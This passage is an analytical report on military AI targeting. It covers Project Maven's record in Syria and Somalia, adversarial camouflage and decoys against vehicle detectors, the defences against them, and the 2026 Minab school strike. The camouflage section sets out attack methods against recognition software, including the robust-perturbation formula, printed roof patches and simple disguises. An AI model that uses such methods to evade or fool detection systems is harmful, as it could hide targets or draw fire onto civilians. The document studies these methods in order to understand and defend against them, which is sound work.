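measures how unusual the image is, and the software can raise an alarm when $d^2$ is large. It fails if the network has learned to ignore whatever makes the image unusual. A network that uses only a vehicle's outline might compute much the same numbers for a tank and for a farm machine of the same shape.

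There are also limits that no method can overcome. Let $f$ be the probability density of familiar images and $u$ that of unfamiliar ones. For any detection rule, the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags and the share of unfamiliar images that it misses add up to at least

$\displaystyle\int \min\big(f(x),u(x)\big)\,dx$

which is the overlap between the two. If the overlap is 30%, a rule that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images must miss at least 25% of unfamiliar ones.

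Finding even this best rule requires knowing $u$, and ordinary training data contain no information about it. The rule has to accept some images outside the training set, or it would reject every new picture of a truck. But some new kind of object might produce exactly the images it accepts, so no method that learns only from familiar images can be guaranteed to detect every kind of unfamiliar one. Engineers have to assume something about the new objects, for example that they will look very different from old ones.

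Some changes are easy to detect without analysing the image. The Air Force program's operators could have compared the sensor type and viewing angle with a record of the training conditions. The same check could cover terrain, season and snow. It would warn the operator not to rely on the displayed confidence, but it wouldn't restore accuracy or detect an unfamiliar vehicle in familiar terrain. There appears to be no public information on whether Maven uses any of these methods.

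### The strike near Barisha

Better image recognition might not have prevented the deaths most closely linked to Maven. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maiming their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

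Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the van carrying Barakat.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the next minute in more detail, based on a confidential Pentagon report. At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, where American soldiers were about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it for 165 metres without trying to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and struck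 it when it kept moving.

NPR calculated that at 15 miles per hour on an unlit road, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. At that speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the warning.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van "displayed hostile intent". The evidence was that it drove towards the soldiers and did not stop. Barakat told NPR that the three men had been working at an olive press and were taking the shortest route to his village. A pilot thought a second explosion showed there were weapons on board, but the Pentagon reported that it could not establish what had exploded. An official withdrew an early claim that someone in the van had fired at the helicopters.

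US Central Command maintained that the men were combatants who had ignored a warning, but it had no record of the intelligence file that an analyst had recommended compiling to support this claim. The first inquiry apparently did not contact Barakat, and an advocacy group has receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the days before. In 2024 NPR reported that a second review was nearly complete, but according to Shabibi the Pentagon never released its results.

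If the men were civilians, as the evidence suggests, Maven's output was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. People appear to have made the error of inferring that its occupants were hostile, whereas Patriot's software made a similar inference itself from an aircraft's path. Maven's detection would count as a success in a test of the system, and a more accurate model would also have detected the vehicle.

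The detection may still have contributed to the deaths, since the commander might not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had seen. It could also have given the troops more time to warn the driver. The public accounts do not give the time between the detection and the warning shots.

Early detection can also protect civilians. In another case, US forces called off a drone strike just before launch when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

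### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether Maven has made strikes safer or more dangerous overall. Shabibi looked for evidence in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, using records of US strikes kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

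| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

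The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The shares differ by about six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +17, so chance alone could produce the difference.

The main difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then the general in charge of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes could have made strikes more frequent and more dangerous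 without any new software.

The timing suggests that the new rules began to increase strikes before Maven arrived, although Maven may have helped the rise continue. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the US military. If that count uses the same definition as Shabibi's, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, mostly under the new rules. Strikes averaged about 76 a year over the next two years.

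The date Maven arrived also doesn't show when it was used. The operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so the period after its arrival includes strikes that it cannot have influenced. In 2018, a US drone strike killed a woman and a child. The Pentagon's investigation, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged their deaths but found that the troops had followed standard procedures. This suggests that the procedures were at least partly at fault, whether or not Maven was in use.

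The death counts depend on which strikes are included. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Shabibi counts at least 104 in only four of those years, probably because that count includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States on weaker evidence. Much of the information from before 2019 also came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If Airwars later searched for reports more or less thoroughly, only the figures for the second period would be affected.

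Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and does not conclude that Maven caused the deaths, only that there is no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because the looser rules could have hidden its effect. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, told Shabibi that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. To test either view, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

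## Camouflage, decoys and images made to fool recognition software

Project Maven's models failed in jungle and snow even though no one was trying to fool them. An army that faces recognition software will also try to fool it on purpose. It can hide a real target, such as a tank, so that the software misses it (a false negative) and the tank survives. It can also make a harmless object look like a target, so that the software flags it (a false positive), which can draw fire onto the people nearby.

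### How an attacker finds a pattern

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to increase the loss.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier if they all push its score in the same direction. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes every pixel by 2% of the range from black to white, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The sum then moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which can take the score from 0.73 to 0.27. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only 0.02.

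A pattern calculated for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method that deals with this by averaging over many viewing conditions. The attacker looks for

$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$

where $x$ is the object's normal appearance, $\delta$ is the change to its surface, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can actually make, for example with colours that a printer can reproduce. Each $t$ is a combination of angle, distance and light drawn from a range $T$, and $t(x+\delta)$ is the picture a camera would take under those conditions. The classifier is $f$, the correct label is $y$, the loss is $L$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over viewing conditions.

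The averaging forces a compromise, because a change that helps from the front may do harm from the side.

### Experiments with camouflaged cars

In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers designed a paint scheme for an Audi in a driving simulator and tested it from all sides, at heights from ground level to steeply overhead. The paint reduced average precision, which combines the share of cars that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, from 90% to 2%. It worked least well at ground level, where the tyres were still visible. The pattern was also less effective when the researchers printed it on 1:24 scale models.

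*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes using an image generator to repaint cars in real aerial photographs from New Zealand. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, made the cars match either the ground around them or something common in the scene, such as a tree or a house. Average precision in detecting the cars fell from 98% to 23%.

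These were edits to photographs, so the camouflage wasn't tested on moving cars. The team also projected patterns onto 3D-printed model cars and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence again fell clearly. The team asked volunteers which method's cars best matched the surroundings, but not whether they could find the cars, so the experiment doesn't show that a human analyst would have missed them.

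Both teams also tested their camouflage on detectors for which they had not designed it:

| | Normal average precision | Detector used for the design | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, simulated car | 90% | 2% | 6% to 28% |
| Fang and colleagues, aerial photographs | 98% | 23% | 19% to 34% |

Without camouflage, the other detectors scored between 90% and 98%. The camouflage therefore usually kept most, but not all, of its effect on a different model. One detector in the aerial test did even worse than the detector used to design the camouflage, perhaps because a car that matches its surroundings is hard for any detector to find. The accuracy of general-purpose models that can read images also fell, from 96% to 11%, when they were tested on recognising whether a picture contained a vehicle.

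These results may overstate how well camouflage would transfer to a secret military detector. All the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested were trained on the same public image collection, so they probably shared some weaknesses. A detector trained on classified footage from other sensors might share fewer of them.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used full knowledge of the detector to design patterns, which they printed and placed on and around real cars. When they added the roof pattern to images digitally, the detector's average precision fell from 56% to 6%. But a random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20%, so simply covering the roof accounted for most of the fall.

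They then printed the roof pattern on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. From about 40 metres up, it reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. From a drone at 60 metres, it reduced confidence to between 21% and 75% of normal. If the detector's normal confidence is 0.9 and it needs 0.5 to report a car, a reduction to 20% of normal (0.18) hides the car, but a reduction to 75% (0.68) does not. Strips laid on the ground around the car had reduced confidence more than the roof pattern in the digital test but did worse outdoors, which suggests that digital tests can be a poor guide to what works on real vehicles.

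An opponent may obtain the detector itself. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. An army that puts its software on thousands of expendable drones should expect its opponents to recover some copies.

Even so, the danger is smaller than the laboratory results suggest, according to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American research institute RAND. The report concluded that patterns designed to hide objects are hard to create and use in the field, partly because the attacker needs to know so much about the system. Cheaper and simpler tricks often work better.

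### Marines and a cardboard box

US Marines demonstrated some of these simpler tricks in a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training a system to recognise people by having a squad of Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day they challenged the Marines to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

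All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

None of them needed a copy of the software or any mathematics. They had spent a week watching which examples the engineers gave the system, and could guess that none included a somersault. A human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box with giggling coming from inside, because people know that boxes don't normally move.

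Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test was not representative of AI in 2023, and systems have improved since then. A detector trained on more varied footage might well recognise a somersaulting Marine. Keeping up with new tricks would be harder, because the Marines could invent one in a day and the engineers would then have to collect new examples and retrain the system.

### Camouflage in Ukraine

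Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, on the war in Ukraine, where both sides can adapt. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate rather than a measured rate, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance. He thought they worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

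In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks painted with zebra stripes. One blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. Navies used similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks striped paint can work because a striped truck doesn't look like the trucks in the training data. But according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he expects any one design to have a "brief shelf life", since developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. A Ukrainian commander quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian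 Drones, Commander Says* (2026) said the stripes would not prevent strikes at all. The commander may be right, particularly where a human pilot picks out the truck. Neither side has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks.

Retraining recognition software to detect vehicles it has missed could also put civilians at risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might wrongly flag similar things, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle.

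Software is sometimes better than people at seeing through deception. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says recognition software can counter camouflage and decoys that can fool the human eye, provided developers keep updating it with new data. The head of one Ukrainian developer, The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that its software can keep following a vehicle through shadows and trees. He said that in preliminary results from one brigade, the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20% to 80%. Following a vehicle is easier than the task Matviyuk described, because the software only has to keep track of a target it has already found.

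### Harmless objects that look like threats

An attacker can use the same mathematics to produce a false positive, by minimising the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of maximising the loss for the correct one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the best-known example, a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern on its shell. A classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles.

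Armies have long built decoys, which can fool recognition software without any mathematics. If an army sets out three convincing dummy launchers for every real one, at most a quarter of the launchers the enemy's software detects will be real, however good the software is. A missile that hits a dummy is wasted, and it can also kill people in a nearby house.

RAND's reassuring conclusion was about hiding objects, so it doesn't settle how practical it would be to make harmless objects look like threats. Someone who wanted to provoke an attack on a civilian vehicle, for example to blame the other side, would need to fool the software only once, whereas a tank crew that relies on camouflage needs it to work every time a drone passes.

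### When fighters imitate civilians

Fighters can also hide by behaving like the people around them. This puts civilians in more danger when the army responds by lowering its threshold, though the imitation itself doesn't raise a civilian's score.

Suppose that an army scores 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the fighters' average is 3 points higher. The army sets its threshold to catch 90% of the fighters. The fighters then change their habits, for instance by carrying phones that they use as civilians do, and the gap between the averages shrinks to 2 points:

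| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fighters adapt | 90 | 429 | 17% |
| After they adapt, same threshold | 61 | 429 | 12% |
| After the army lowers the threshold to catch 90% again | 90 | 2,362 | 4% |

To catch another 29 fighters, the army flags another 1,933 civilians, none of whom has changed their behaviour. A commander who looks only at the detection rate would think the system had recovered. Lie detectors have the same problem when liars use a language model to rewrite their stories.

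The army could instead keep the threshold and accept that it will miss more fighters, or look for evidence that is harder to imitate. *Additional Protocol I* forbids fighters to kill by pretending to be civilians, but it doesn't release the other side from its duties towards real civilians when they do.

### What the defences guarantee

In adversarial training, developers search for patterns that fool their own classifier, add the altered pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat. This usually makes the classifier much harder to fool with the same kind of pattern, but often less accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker may still fool it by finding a different kind of change or searching harder.

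Certified robustness does provide a mathematical guarantee, but a narrow one. In a method known as randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability $p$, no change smaller than

$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64.

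The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. But turning a single colour pixel from black to white already exceeds the limit, because each pixel has three values and changing all of them is a change of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread across a picture, but not a sheet of paper on a car roof, which changes many pixels by a lot.

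Other certificates are meant for patches. The software classifies many copies of a picture, each with a different part covered, so that any patch up to a certain size is hidden in at least one copy. By comparing the answers, it can sometimes prove that no such patch could have changed the result. The proof wouldn't apply to a truck with stripes all over it or a Marine under a box. Neither kind of certificate shows that the original label was right.

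A second type of sensor can help against attacks that no certificate covers. Paint doesn't hide the heat of an engine, and a wooden tank has no engine. How much the second sensor helps depends on how the army combines the two. Suppose that a camera misses 90% of camouflaged tanks and wrongly flags 90% of wooden ones, while a thermal sensor misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

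| | Camouflaged tanks missed | Wooden tanks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 90% |
| Either sensor is enough | 18% | 91% |
| Both sensors must agree | 92% | 9% |

An army that is worried about missing tanks will let either sensor raise the alarm, which leaves it as exposed to decoys as it was with the camera alone. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false positives, and so probably protects civilians better, but camouflage then works about as well as it did against the camera. In this example the army would do best to trust only the thermal sensor, until the enemy learned to cover its engines and put heaters in its decoys.

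Attackers may also break into the computer instead of manipulating the image. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) considers ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Encrypting a drone's software makes it harder for an opponent to copy the classifier and design a pattern against it, but does not protect against simple disguises such as cardboard boxes.

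DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019, sought defences that work against broad classes of attack rather than a single known one, and developed shared tools for testing them. A later DARPA programme, SABER, pays specialists to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. These tests can reveal weaknesses before an enemy finds them, but they can't prove that none are left.

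## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the American targeting database still listed it as part of the base. An outdated record like this can lead an army to mistake a building for a military target even if nobody has disguised it and no software has misread a picture of it.

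The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American news organisations, and they disagree about how much AI contributed.

### The attack

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. AP has reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and when the news reached the school, staff telephoned parents to collect their children. Many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who said this happened at about 11.16 a.m. and that a second missile followed less than a minute later. The second missile hit the prayer room, where staff had gathered some of the children for safety. An Iranian official reported three hits, but AP could not verify the number.

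Weapons experts identified fragments found at the school as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and the base. That pattern suggests a planned attack on several buildings, including the school.

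A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council agreed, finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). According to an early American assessment, US forces did not intentionally target a school. Both findings can be true, because the planners may have aimed at the building believing it was military.

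Estimates of the number of dead have varied:

| Source of the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Early press reports, March | 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 |
| UN mission, September | At least 156 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 |

The highest figure dates from the first two weeks, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave it as a minimum. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, so early counts were bound to be rough. The prosecutor's later total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars compiled its own list of 157 names, 123 of them children, and found independent sources for nearly all the prosecutor's names. The true number is therefore probably close to 156.

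### From base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarises CNN's reporting. By 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings were visible from space. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found the school in a local business listing.

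The school kept some connection with the base, but a school beside a base, or even inside its outer wall, is a civilian object unless the military uses the school itself. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard and other state institutions, and some pupils were the children of officers. According to AP's analysis, it was inside the same outer wall as the base. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the school itself as a base when he told Congress about a strike on "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base".

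### The analyst's note

CENTCOM officers produced the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, according to preliminary findings that the New York Times reported in March. The building had presumably been classified correctly when it was part of the base, but nobody updated the record after it became a school.

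The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and people reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database. An official similarly told AP that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies, and that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

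The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. American target data in Syria was already sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and government auditors criticised the system in 2020.

Old imagery may not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrance and the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. If the date is right, a careful look at even the old imagery might have raised doubts. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or the imagery was less detailed than the commercial images that journalists later examined.

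### Other chances to catch the error

The US military also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told AP that officials there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

Under the previous administration, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. Bloomberg reported in September that Hegseth had cut such staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Erfan (2026) adds that CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Erfan's article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, appeared in a partisan newsletter and summarises Bloomberg's investigation.

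Even working for a week without sleep, one person could have spent only ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, too little to check the list properly. A team of 25 analysts, each working a 40-hour week, could have spent an hour on each target.

American doctrine also provides for target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

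### Maven Smart System

CENTCOM planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. According to a description by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a given target, then drafts options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) explains that it can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. With the system, staff can plan in minutes what used to take hours or days.

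The unreliable image recognition of earlier Maven models was probably not the problem in Minab. The base was a fixed site that nobody needed software to find, and former officials told Albergotti that it had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades.

Combining data doesn't necessarily make a false label easier to spot. If a map, a target file and a summary of that file all come from the same DIA entry, their agreement is no extra evidence that a building belongs to a naval base. Combining data would have helped if the data had included the 2019 note or the school's website.

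The speed of the campaign made checking targets harder. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg. Staff had prepared many of these in advance and could work in parallel, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long they had to review each target. But Bloomberg also reported that an order in late February for an extensive assault left them much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

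### What Claude did

Some early reports blamed Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and says that language models could not yet make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in choosing the targets. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, Cooper confirmed that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but said that people always made the final decision.

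These accounts may partly describe the same work. If a language model summarises thousands of files, and other software uses the summaries to rank targets, one official might say that the model suggested the targets and another that it only summarised documents.

No public evidence appears to show whether Claude processed the file on Minab. If it did, and the file called the building a naval facility, an accurate summary would have repeated the mistake. To have much chance of finding the mistake, a model would have needed access to other sources and instructions to look for contradictions.

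### Two explanations that can both be right

Albergotti's sources, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike, blamed human error. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led process, and even an internet search might have revealed the school.

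Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI, according to Bloomberg's September investigation. Some CENTCOM personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

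Bloomberg's sources were probably better informed, since they had taken part in the review, whereas much of Albergotti's account describes what would normally happen before such a strike. But they too are anonymous, and the review is secret. They named AI as one of several causes, so headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" exaggerate.

The two accounts mostly explain different failures. People and old data account for the false label, and overreliance on AI may explain why nobody corrected it. Maven could have worked exactly as designed, and misread no image, while still passing a false label to planners who thought it would have flagged an error.

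Some invented numbers show how a missing warning can mislead. Let $r$ be the share of target records that are out of date, and $d$ the share of those that the software flags. If it never flags a correct record, the chance that an unflagged record is out of date is

$P(\text{out of date}\mid\text{no warning})=\dfrac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d)+(1-r)}$

Suppose that 5% of the records are out of date and that planners believe the software flags 90% of them. They will then estimate that an unflagged record has about a 0.5% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for this, $d$ is zero and the chance is still 5%. On a list of 1,000 targets, they would expect about five out-of-date records when there were really 50.

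This differs a little from the usual kind of automation bias, because the planners may have deferred to the absence of any mention of the school in Maven's output, rather than to any information it gave about the school.

The law presumes that a school is in civilian use only when there is doubt, and the old record gave planners no reason to doubt. The duty to verify a target is more useful here because it applies even when everyone feels certain.

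### Using AI to check the list

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan takes this as a sign that the company was fixing the gap investigators had found. That is plausible, but Palantir could have added the safeguards without having been responsible for their absence. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm already included instructions to use AI to reduce risk.

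Software could make such a check by comparing new satellite images with old ones and flagging new walls, entrances or markings. The military already had computer vision that could do this, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally requested it only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Software could also compare the target list with public maps and business listings, as some targeting experts proposed to the Los Angeles Times, or search for notes in databases not linked to the official one.

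False alarms matter much less in software that checks for outdated records than in software that looks for enemies. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 records are out of date, and that a checking program flags 80% of these and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 40 outdated records and 95 correct ones. Fewer than a third of its warnings are right, but if each record takes an hour to investigate, analysts could get through all the flagged ones in 135 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole list. It makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm only adds an hour of work, while a missed error may kill many people.

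Ten bad records would remain among the 865 that the program did not flag. If analysts stopped checking those altogether, they would again be treating the absence of a warning as proof that the records were correct. The program's check would also fail if it used the same old data as the target list, or if a building had changed since the last image. An enemy who knew about the check could fool it by painting playground markings on a barracks.

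### The error rate on the first day

One known error among more than 1,000 targets is an error rate of less than 0.1%. The real rate is probably higher, because a destroyed school attracts attention, but few people outside Iran would hear about a missile hitting an empty warehouse that once held military supplies.

American and UN investigators also disagree about which strikes the US carried out. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 incidents that the New York Times had described, and found only one, Minab, that matched a US strike. The UN mission attributed another attack on the same day as Minab to US missiles. That attack hit a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. CENTCOM denies responsibility for it.

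Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would be a poor measure of the harm, because the school would count as one wrong target, the same as an empty warehouse.

### The unpublished report

Within a week, military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike. The Pentagon then ordered a more senior inquiry. President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he acknowledged that "mistakes are made", but soon afterwards told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

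Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearly finished. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for its results. That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into the matter.

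The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. It considered the school clearly identifiable and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

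On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered the decision. By then the report had been almost complete for months. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has released it since the elections, but no news of a release seems to have appeared by early December. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

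## Weapon detectors in schools and public transport

On 20 October 2025, a camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but people who had missed the cancellation acted on the alert, and armed police came and handcuffed the student. Similarly, the note that might have saved the school in Minab stayed in a tool with no link to the target database.

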